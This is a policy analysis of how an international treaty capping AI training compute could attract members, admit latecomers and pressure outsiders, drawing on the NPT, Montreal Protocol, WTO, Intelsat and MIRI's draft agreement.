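Suppose that each state still racing has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, independently of the others. The total risk is about 65% with ten racers, 47% with six, and 10% with one, so each state that drops out noticeably lowers the risk. If each state's chance is instead 90%, catastrophe is practically certain with ten racers, 99% likely with two, and still 90% likely with one, so restraint by nine states hardly matters unless the tenth also stops.

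Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the truth is close to the second case. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If this is right, partial restraint postpones the eventual danger but barely reduces it.

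A full agreement can be easier to keep when a single holdout would remove the benefit for everyone. This resembles a weakest-link game, in which the state that does least determines the result for all. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) applies the idea to controlling a virus. In the ten-state example, suppose that restraint is worth 10 to each state if all ten restrain and nothing otherwise, at the same cost of 3.5. A member that leaves the full agreement then goes from a net gain of 6.5 to 0, so no penalty is needed. The "all ten or nobody" clause also becomes believable, because the nine remaining states would each lose 3.5 by continuing to restrain.

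The difficulty then becomes getting every state to join. If no state shows restraint, none gains by starting alone, so that outcome is also stable. Caparrós and Finus warn that reaching the better outcome is not trivial even for identical countries, and that differing countries also face a cooperation problem. A government that sees less danger in AI, or more profit, may refuse to join even if all the others are ready.

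*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic. It describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which no rational state would want to build the technology if it had even limited trust that others were not building it. Strong enforcement would then probably be unnecessary. The argument works well if governments agree that a superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. But a government that put the risk at 1% and expected lasting military dominance in return would reason quite differently, and the members might not be able to tell which kind of government they were dealing with.

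An agreement would be easier to hold together if everyone knew where the danger began. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that a known threshold for catastrophe can turn a free-riding problem into a coordination game, since each large emitter can see that its own restraint is needed. Uncertainty about the threshold reverses this. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows what scale of AI training would be particularly dangerous, so a state can always hope that its own next training run will be safe.

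#### If more racers mean more danger

Partial restraint may also do more than buy time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016), which Scher and colleagues cite, models development teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. Extra teams can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. A coalition of four would then reduce the danger both by removing four projects and by making the others feel less rushed. But if the leaders drop out, the states behind them may race harder because first place is now open.

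Racing also gives outsiders an advantage over members, which Barrett's model leaves out. A state that cuts its pollution does not usually fear that a neighbour that keeps polluting will gain power over it. Suppose that every member loses 0.5 in ground for each state still racing. Four members would lose 2.5 each by restraining, and restraint would leave members better off only once there were six of them. Rivalry of this kind raises the number of states that have to start together.

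*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements between two racing blocs by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning. The smaller that improvement, and the more the agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe, the more stable it should be. Fast detection also helps, because if members can check one another almost in real time, a defector has only hours to do something decisive before the others can respond. An outsider can make the agreement less stable, because a member that sees a third state gaining ground has less to lose by defecting.

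### How much time would a partial halt buy?

Scher and colleagues estimate about six months for an American halt and a couple of years for a joint halt with China, based on country trends published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson of the research group Epoch AI. The six- and seven-month figures are close, but both come from comparing how models perform on tests, so they could share the same errors. Developers may also have better models that they have not released.

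A lead of seven months means roughly that Chinese developers would need that long to reach the point where the Americans stopped, if they kept up their pace. A halt would not necessarily delay catastrophe by the same amount, because any danger beyond that point would take longer to arrive, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far the current frontier is from superintelligence. The followers might also slow down without a leader to learn from, or speed up, with more money and government support, when they saw a chance to take the lead.

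Whether a halt that includes China would hold depends heavily on how far an outsider could get with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, an outsider with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could match the leaders' last models before the halt in about two years through better algorithms alone. An outsider with a hundredth would need about four years. Algorithms might improve more slowly if the members, who employ most of the researchers, had stopped this research at home.

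Algorithmic progress might also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years' progress. Another invention like that could cancel most of the delay a joint halt was meant to provide. An outsider with enough money could also buy chips and build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

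A joint halt of a couple of years is shorter than Scher and colleagues want. They want to stop for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, potentially decades, and doubt that even five years would be enough. They see the joint halt mainly as a chance to bring in everyone else before it ends.

### Founding with or without the United States and China

The ten states in Barrett's model are identical, so it does not matter which of them join, as *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* notes of such models. For AI, the choice of members matters a great deal. If the total benefit of restraint were still 10, but the United States and China accounted for 4 each and the other eight states for 0.25 each, a treaty between the two leading states would be worth 8 to every state, and a treaty among the other eight only 2.

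If each leader gives up 6 by restraining, each gains a net 2 when both restrain and loses a net 2 when it restrains alone. Neither has a reason to leave, since the other would then stop restraining too. A treaty between two states is also simple to bring into force. Diallo, who studied entry-into-force rules, notes that it typically takes effect once the second state has signed.

Scher and colleagues give two further reasons to start with these countries: most frontier development happens there, and together they have enough influence to attract nearly all the others. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, also expect other states to have a strong incentive to sign if both adopted a treaty. Scher and colleagues would begin with only these two on the Executive Council, partly because an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments have to approve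 a change. The draft on the book's website gives seats to all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and to ten elected members, an arrangement other states might find easier to accept.

The main objection is that neither leader may be willing. As Scher and colleagues wrote, neither was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. The Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 did not produce a limit either. Other governments could start sooner by themselves, agreeing on definitions, training inspectors and preparing a text for when Washington and Beijing change their minds. Some of these countries also make chips or chipmaking machines, which would give them some leverage over both.

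But a cap that bound only these governments would gain almost no time, because the two leaders, the United States and China, would carry on as before. Its members would fall further behind and, if a single racer is enough to cause a catastrophe, would be hardly any safer. States that want to start early would probably do better to write a cap that takes effect only once both leaders have ratified it. Japan or Britain could then ratify straight away without giving anything up. The threat to have no cap unless both leaders join would also be believable, because the other members would be better off with no cap than with one that left both leaders out.

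## How do newcomers join, and on what terms?

When a few states agree on a cap, they need a way to admit others later. If joining is easy, they may let in a state that has no intention of keeping to the cap, but if it is hard, a government that wants to join may spend years outside, building data centres in the meantime. A state may also build more before it joins if it expects the terms to let it keep what it has built.

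### Joining without permission

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. Article IX allows a state that did not sign before the treaty took effect to accede at any time, without a vote by the existing parties. Scher and colleagues put the membership at 191.

Some important states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than two decades after it took effect. South Africa acceded in 1991, after dismantling six nuclear bombs, and China and France followed in 1992. None of them had to bargain with every party first. If each party had held a veto, South Africa might have waited much longer, since many African governments still had sanctions against it.

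Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot turn away an insincere state. North Korea acceded in 1985, did not admit inspectors under the treaty until 1992, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. It may never have meant to comply. Its membership still helped the other members somewhat, because inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium in 1992.

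Miotti and Wasil also chose open accession for their global compute cap. Their treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it and would bind each later state 30 days after that state deposited its document to join. Newcomers would have to report their large concentrations of advanced chips, but the parties would still have to negotiate a procedure for independent investigations. A state could therefore be a member for some time before anyone could check its report. Drafters could avoid this, without giving anyone a veto, by withholding a state's membership benefits until inspectors had verified its chips.

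### Votes for active states

Any member of the United Nations can accede to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. Under Article IX, however, a state that accedes can take part in decisions only while it shows its interest in Antarctica through "substantial scientific research activity", such as setting up a research station. The twelve original signatories keep their votes whether or not they do any research.

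About half of the treaty's almost sixty parties have this voting rank, known as consultative status. China acceded in 1983, opened its first station in February 1985 and had a vote by October. The states that already have votes decide by consensus whether a newcomer's research is substantial enough. In 2024 they failed to agree on giving a vote to either Canada or Belarus.

The rule also gives a state a reason to build a station even where it would add little to science. Many states built theirs on King George Island, which is relatively easy to reach. An unneeded research station does limited harm, but adding a frontier AI developer could be dangerous, so an AI agreement should not award votes for having large data centres or powerful models. It could award them for contributions that help the agreement work, such as supplying inspectors or developing better ways to verify how chips are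 used.

### Joining by negotiation or consent

A state that wants to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) must negotiate its own terms. A working party of members examines its trade rules, and individual members bargain with it over access to its market. Two-thirds of the members must approve the final terms, although in practice they decide by consensus.

This gives the members considerable leverage. China applied in 1986 to rejoin the WTO's predecessor and became a WTO member only in 2001. It rewrote much of its trade law and accepted terms that the founders had not, including a rule that for twelve years made it easier for other members to restrict sudden increases in imports from China. Russia's accession took nineteen years. Georgia held it up near the end, until the two countries agreed on how to monitor trade through two breakaway Georgian regions.

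Members of an AI agreement might want similar leverage over a state they distrust, but delaying its entry might put less pressure on it. A WTO applicant goes without some trade benefits while it negotiates, which encourages it to settle. A state applying to join a compute cap can keep training models above the cap until it joins, so it may be in no hurry. The members could refuse to open negotiations until the applicant had limited its training runs to the cap, though they would need a way to check.

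The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 governments that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, admits new members by consensus. India applied in 2016 with American support. China objected that India was not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the group did not admit India. The Council of Europe's AI convention gives its parties a similar veto over newcomers.

A veto over new members is easier to justify when members get access to secrets. States that share details of AI models, or of weaknesses in chip monitoring, have good reason to choose who sees them. They have much less reason to stop another state from promising to stay within the cap. An AI agreement could let any state accept the cap and require existing members' consent only for joining the bodies that handle sensitive information.

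The WTO admits "separate customs territories" as well as states, which let Taiwan join less than a month after China. An AI agreement would also need some arrangement with Taiwan because its chip factories are so important. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling it on Taiwan's relationship with the NPT. Taiwan is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

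### Starting small and renegotiating

Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite system, began with a small group and a promise to revise the terms. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, recounts this history as a possible model for AI. Forethought uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks.

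The United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964 to create Intelsat, a satellite communications system. The United States preferred a small group because it would agree faster, and expected to persuade developing countries to accept its terms later. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from its international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. Later members could hold at most 17% of the votes between them, however many joined, and the rules guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%.

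The allies still had some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5% from others, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could eventually overrule the Europeans.

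The interim agreements also obliged the United States to convene talks, open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, on permanent agreements. Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from an American company to Intelsat itself, with a transition until 1979. An assembly gave each country one vote, although votes in the bodies more involved in daily operations still depended on how much each member used the system. Latecomers waited years for this larger say, but in the meantime members received satellite service, technical information and a return on their investment.

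#### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which is presented as work in progress, applies the model to a joint project to build AGI. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, so the plan would restrict development as well as create a joint developer.

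Other countries could join later by buying shares, and the founders would encourage China to do so. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. States that refrained from frontier training would receive 10%. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

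Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders would have 67% of the votes between them, so if they all agreed, they would never need a latecomer's vote.

The project's draft treaty describes these arrangements as interim, as Intelsat's first agreements were. The members would settle permanent ones within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. The comparison with satellites is weakest on this point. Intelsat's latecomers could wait for a better deal because the United States' early lead in satellites did not give it lasting control over them. If AGI gave its developers a decisive advantage, the states waiting for permanent terms might have little left to bargain with by then.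 They would be safer with a fixed date, preferably one before AGI arrived.

### What attracts late joiners

Access to technology is one inducement to join. Article IV of the NPT recognises every party's right to use nuclear energy peacefully and gives all parties a right to take part in exchanges of equipment and information. In return, the parties without nuclear weapons accept inspections. This inducement was weakened because India and some other states outside the treaty could also buy reactors. Until 1992, the main suppliers did not generally require a buyer to accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities.

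Scher and colleagues would make the benefit more exclusive. Only parties could own or operate large numbers of AI chips, and only under supervision. A party could run existing AI models and train smaller ones, as long as inspectors could confirm that it was not using its chips for anything the agreement forbids. Parties could normally sell chips to each other, though the agreement's technical body would track the sales.

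The draft sets stricter terms for the machines that make chips. Selling these to another party would need the agreement of both the United States and China, partly because a state could join, build up its own chip industry with the members' help, and then leave. Chips typically last only a few years, but a factory can supply a country for much longer. The risk of withdrawal is also why the draft lets the two countries limit how many AI chips the parties produce each year.

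This offer would appeal most to a state that expected to lose its chip supply by staying out. A state that could still buy chips freely would come under supervision and gain nothing in return, so the offer depends on the members' ability to deny chips to outsiders. The offer could also discourage states from stockpiling chips before they join, since they would expect to be able to buy them as members.

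Scholefield and colleagues review two other forms of access, a joint research project and the sharing of AI technology with states far from the frontier. Sharing may also suit the leading countries, since it could enlarge the market for their products. A state with no prospect of building a frontier model gives up little by accepting a cap, so useful, low-priced AI services might be enough to persuade it.

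#### Money and time

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals drew in China and India by offering more generous terms. Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its reductions by ten years. China and India still stayed out at first and asked for help with the cost of switching to substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

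Other considerations, including restrictions on trade with non-parties, probably mattered too, but the timing fits what both governments had asked for. The fund also gave poorer countries a say in how the money was spent, since developing and industrialised countries hold equal numbers of seats on its executive committee.

Members of an AI agreement could fairly easily offer newcomers money, either to pay for inspections or to compensate companies that had to move their chips into monitored buildings. Extra time to comply is harder to offer. A small country that used ozone-depleting chemicals for another ten years did limited damage, but a ten-year exemption from a compute cap would allow the training runs the cap is meant to prevent. Members could safely give a newcomer extra time to pass laws or move small clusters of chips, as long as the limit on training applied from the first day.

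Forethought's proposal would give some benefits to states that never join its project. A country that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, permission to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also share in the 10% of equity set aside for such countries, half of which would be divided equally and half by population. These terms may suit a government willing to accept restraint but unwilling to submit to an organisation in which the United States has most of the votes.

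### The cut-off problem

If early and late joiners have different rights, the agreement needs a rule to separate them. The NPT does this by date, defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The date fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could gain the higher status by rushing to test a device.

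India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which set the cutoff at 1 January 1967. It can still join, but only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons and opening all its nuclear facilities to inspection. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Changing the cutoff would take an amendment, which a majority of the parties must approve, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

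The treaty's supporters can reply that moving the date would show every other government that building a bomb eventually brings recognition. South Africa disarmed and joined on the existing terms, though it did so when its security and politics were changing fast. India has shown no interest in doing the same.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group partly worked around the NPT's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states by exempting India from its rule that buyers must accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, admit inspectors to the civilian ones and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. The exemption brought more of India's nuclear programme under inspection, but it also gave India one of the main benefits of NPT membership without requiring it to disarm. States that had given up the option of nuclear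 weapons could reasonably resent this.

#### Rewarding a build-up

A later cut-off creates the opposite danger, because a state has a reason to build first and join afterwards if its allowance depends on what it has when it joins. The Montreal Protocol created this risk by basing developing countries' limits for the main controlled chemicals on their average use from 1995 to 1997, since using more in those years could raise a country's later allowance. It limited the reward for a build-up by capping the starting point at 0.3 kilograms per person. For industrialised countries, it based limits on use in 1986, the year before the protocol opened for signature.

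In AI, the terms of joining depend heavily on what happens to models that already exist. Suppose again that a third state trains a model at ten times the cap in spring and joins in autumn. Miotti and Wasil would ban possessing and using AI systems above the cap as well as developing them, so the newcomer would have to give up its model and would have wasted the money it spent on training.

Scher and colleagues would let states keep models trained before the agreement took effect, but would limit further training of each one to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their cap for new models. They count between 50 and 100 models above the cap in mid-2025. Developers had published many of these for anyone to download, so a ban on using them would be impossible to enforce. A ban would also require American and Chinese companies to give up products they were already selling, which their governments would be unlikely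 to accept.

The draft does not deal separately with a model that an outsider trains after the agreement takes effect and before it joins. Nothing in the text clearly requires the newcomer to give up this model, so the newcomer would probably keep it. The members' reasons for keeping their own older models are weaker here, at least if the newcomer has not released its model. The members could let every state keep models trained before a single published date, and require newcomers to delete or lock away any models above the cap trained later. That would remove most of the reward for waiting to join. It might also deter a state that had already trained such a model from joining, and the members would then have to decide whether to make an exception to bring that state under the cap.

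### What the MIRI draft offers newcomers

None of the fifteen articles in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft by Scher and colleagues covers signature, accession or entry into force, so the draft does not specify how a state would join. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, a state that wanted to accede might therefore need the consent of every existing party, which is odd for an agreement meant to include every state. The draft leaves many details to negotiators, probably including this one.

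The omission affects other provisions, including the deadline for declaring chips. Each party would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find its larger chip clusters and place them in declared facilities, so a state that joined in the second year would have missed the deadline before it became a party. Negotiators could fix this by counting the 120 days from each state's accession.

#### Who decides

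The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and decide by consensus. They could invite other parties to join debates, but not to vote. They could also add members to the council, and Scher and colleagues expect them to consider states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". This criterion is realistic, but it repeats the problem with Antarctic research stations, because a state could improve its chances of a seat by acquiring more chips or a stronger AI industry.

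The United States and China would have considerable power over everyone else. Any training run large enough to require approval would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, wherever it took place. The two governments could amend the agreement by themselves, while other parties could only make recommendations. Inspecting a suspected secret site would also require the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory, while countries such as Japan or Brazil could not. In partial compensation, only council members would pay for the agreement's regular budget.

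A government without a frontier developer could object that it would face the same risk from AI as the two leaders but have no vote on how to limit it. Its companies would need permission for research that American and Chinese companies had already done. Forethought concedes that the founding group it proposes is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It argues that a small group can agree faster, and that the alternative may be a single country making all the decisions.

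Scher and colleagues also give speed as their reason for a small council, since changes in AI could make a limit unsafe within months. Under their draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The argument from speed is strong for emergencies but much weaker for amending the agreement, admitting new members or choosing who sits on the council, which can usually wait a few months. Two rivals that must agree on everything may also be slow. Intelsat's rules suggest a compromise, in which important decisions need some support from other members, but need less of it after a fixed period. Thirty days might suit AI better than sixty. Other states would then have a real chance to object but could not block a decision permanently.

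#### Joining in stages

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe one hypothetical route to the full agreement:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips and hold early talks with other interested governments.
2. The two set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems each year, and notify each other before major training runs. Other states begin to disclose information voluntarily.
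3. The two lead negotiations on the cap and test ways to verify how chips are used. Other states make commitments on safety and invest in shared research.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Members use the time it buys to work on the problems that make superintelligence unsafe.
6. Members put the solutions into practice and develop superintelligence safely.

The existing US–China dialogue and the planned incident channel cover small parts of the first two stages. Staging lets other governments take part early with little effort, using reporting formats that the US and China have already tried. The second stage also includes pooled resources, so a country could benefit from AI without building a complete programme of its own. But the third stage leaves the US and China in charge of the negotiations, and most other states would probably have little influence over the terms.

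Outsiders would also learn from the early stages that a cap was coming, perhaps years before it applied. A state that wanted a large model or a stock of chips would then have a reason to get them soon. The United States and China could reduce this incentive by announcing in the first stage that models trained after the announcement would receive no special treatment. Other states would probably accept this cutoff only if it also applied to the two leaders, so American and Chinese developers would have to start holding back before the agreement existed.

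## What can members do about states that stay out?

Some states will turn down even generous terms. Members can then refuse to trade with them in the goods the agreement limits, impose wider sanctions or, at the extreme, use force. They have some reason to act even against a harmless outsider. MIRI points out in a reply to critics of its draft agreement that members still have to monitor such a state, and that the burden is heaviest early on, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work.

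### What the Montreal Protocol banned

Members can ban trade in the controlled goods with states outside the agreement, or put conditions on it. The usual model for such a non-party trade measure is the Montreal Protocol, which first controlled five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Article 4 required parties to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties by January 1990, a year after the protocol took effect.

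The Montreal Protocol's rule on exports was weaker at first. In the 1987 version of *Article 4* (UN Environment Programme), the ban on exports to non-parties applied only to developing-country parties, from 1993. Industrialised parties could still export to non-parties, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption, which the protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports. If an industrialised party made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party, all 100 counted against its limit. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), this rule was meant to make exporting countries persuade their customers to join. Later amendments banned exports to non-parties for every party.

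Parties also agreed on a list of six kinds of product that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols. The list took effect in May 1992 and gave them a year to stop importing these products from non-parties. They also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as flash-frozen food and electronics cleaned with CFCs. A technical panel advised against this in 1993 because inspectors would often find no trace of the chemical, and where they could detect it, the tests would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer was worth.

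#### A non-party that complies

Paragraph 8 of the article lets a meeting of the parties exempt a non-party from the trade bans if that state fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to show this. In the 1987 version, the exemption covered only imports from the state, but in the current text of UNEP's *Article 4* it also covers exports to it. The state must comply with Article 4 too, so it has to refuse the banned trade with other outsiders. A 1992 decision listed in UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* applied the paragraph to Colombia.

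The exemption makes sense because a state that stops using CFCs helps the ozone layer just as much whether or not it has ratified the treaty. But the exemption also weakens the incentive to join, since a state that complies from outside can keep trading with members without promising to comply in future. That state can still lose the exemption if it stops complying.

Under Article 4, paragraph 9 of the Montreal Protocol, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it has ratified the protocol. In 1997 the protocol had 163 parties, but only 72 had ratified its Copenhagen amendment, so more than half counted as non-parties for the chemicals the amendment added. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to members that accepted the original cap but refused a stricter one.

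Negotiators can copy a fairly standard provision that restricts trade with non-parties but exempts those that comply with the treaty's rules. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), written for the plastics treaty talks, lists it among the most common provisions on non-parties.

### Did the bans persuade states to join?

South Korea, which joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, is the best evidence that the treaty's trade restrictions persuaded states to join. It made 52% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1990, up from 36% a year earlier, and could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of giving them up were also much higher than the aid it could expect. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to its main markets, the United States and Europe.

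The threat that mattered most to South Korea may have been the one to restrict imports of goods made with CFCs, which would have covered electronics. The parties dropped that idea as impractical the year after South Korea joined. If that threat did help persuade South Korea, it worked partly because nobody had yet tried to carry it out.

At first, few other countries joined because of the bans. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined until the parties agreed in 1990 to help pay their costs. The OECD considers that money critical to bringing in India and China. Once those two had joined, countries still outside had so few trading partners left that joining made sense for nearly all of them. The OECD does not think anyone can separate the effect of the bans from that of the money. South Korea also had other reasons to join, including a ten-year grace period and signs that multinational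 companies were already abandoning CFCs.

Duncan Brack, who studied the trade provisions in 1996, was more confident and concluded that they had contributed significantly to attracting signatories. Some negotiators later told him that the bans' main aim was to attract members, while others said it was to stop industry moving to non-parties. More recently, *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the protocol's amendments. This offers only limited support for the bans, because the study concerns trade agreements rather than trade bans, and governments that open their markets may be readier to ratify environmental treaties anyway.

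The bans probably worked best on medium-sized exporters, after the largest countries had joined for other reasons. An AI agreement would start from that position only if it included both the United States and China from the beginning.

### Chemical and nuclear supplies

The Chemical Weapons Convention grades its trade rules by how dangerous and how useful a chemical is. Schedule 1 covers chemicals such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and parties may transfer them only to each other and only for a few purposes, such as medical research. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can also be used to make mustard gas. Since April 2000, three years after the convention took effect, parties have been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other parties.

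Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, an ingredient of many plastics. A non-party can still buy these, but its government must first provide an end-use certificate in which it lists the users and quantities and promises that nobody will use the chemicals for weapons or pass them on. The parties agreed to consider stricter rules after five years but never adopted a ban.

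An AI agreement could grade its trade restrictions in the same way, banning sales of chipmaking machines and AI chips to non-parties and requiring certificates for ordinary chips. The three-year delay, which gave outsiders time to join before they lost their supplies, would be less useful because a joint American and Chinese halt might itself gain only a couple of years.

Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to a state without recognised nuclear weapons, whether or not that state has joined the treaty, only if international inspectors can check how it uses them. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group went further and required inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities.

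In 2008, some of the group's own members pushed to exempt India from this stricter condition. The United States wanted India as a strategic partner, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tougher terms, including an end to trade if India tested another bomb, but accepted softer wording after heavy American lobbying. India was soon importing uranium from several countries, and critics argued that this freed its own scarce uranium for weapons. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one, but China sold it more reactors, claiming that an earlier agreement covered them.

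Colombia got its exemption from the Montreal Protocol's bans by complying with the controls, whereas India got an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules without accepting the condition that applied to everyone else. India had a large market and powerful friends, and the group's consensus rule delayed its exemption but did not prevent it. A future outsider that buys a lot of chips, such as India or one of the Gulf states, could put members of an AI agreement under the same pressure. Members would probably find it easier to resist such requests if they had agreed in advance what an outsider must do to qualify for an exemption.

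### Why AI chips suit a trade ban

A trade ban works best on goods that outsiders need, cannot make for themselves and cannot easily disguise. AI chips fit this description well. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors they use. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. An inspector could recognise an AI chip by its large memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices. A ban on circuit boards cleaned with CFCs would be harder to enforce, because an inspector could not tell whether a factory had used the chemicals.

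Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so an outsider's stock loses its value if the outsider cannot buy more. A chip ban makes staying out less attractive, like the penalties that stabilise a coalition in Barrett's model. It also makes the outsider less able to build what the members fear, so it does some good even if the outsider never joins.

#### How the MIRI draft would deny them

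Scher and colleagues divide the ban among three articles of their draft. Article V requires each party to gather its AI chips into facilities where inspectors can monitor them. This requirement applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any transfer of AI chips requires two weeks' notice and approval from the agreement's technical body.

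Under Article VI, the technical body would coordinate efforts to track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Requests to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to a non-party would face a "presumption of denial". Other advanced chips could go to non-parties only with the technical body's permission. That last rule is very broad, because the draft defines an advanced chip as any chip made with a 28-nanometre or newer process, which includes many of the chips in phones and cars. The rule would put heavy pressure on non-parties but also make the ban harder to present as a narrow safety measure.

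Article VII lets inspectors check what the chips are doing. An outsider could still rent computing power from a data centre in a member state but could not use it for a forbidden training run. The draft's commentary suggests that members could also ban such rentals, or cut off outsiders' access to AI models, if they needed to. In its reply to critics, MIRI adds a ban on importing AI services developed in non-member states, whose companies might otherwise undercut members' companies by spending less on safety.

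The ban would have to be extremely tight because the cap is low. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, about 400 could reach it in a month. Those 400 chips would fit in 50 ordinary AI servers and cost roughly $12 million at 2025 prices. An outsider with about 4,000 could reach ten times the cap in a month.

#### Certifying whole jurisdictions

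Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a different basis for trade restrictions in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would set standards for overseeing AI and certify jurisdictions that met them. It would assess how each state regulates its developers and leave the oversight of individual companies to the state. Certified states would ban imports from uncertified ones if the goods' supply chain involved AI, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips. The organisation could require both bans for certification, so that every certified state helped to enforce them.

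One proposal for international AI certification is modelled partly on the Financial Action Task Force, a body of about forty members that sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks treat listed countries as risky, so even governments that do not belong to the body change their laws to get off the lists. Certification could put similar pressure on a state that wanted customers for its AI products but would not join a treaty.

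The import ban has the same weakness as the proposed ban on goods made with CFCs. Customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to help design a machine part, and as AI spreads, most goods will be made with some help from AI. A ban on AI services themselves, together with a ban on chip sales, would be much easier to enforce. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a state could pass the assessment while its army trained a dangerous model.

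### Export controls and smuggling today

The United States already tries to deny AI chips to a rival. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added controls on the tools their companies make. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

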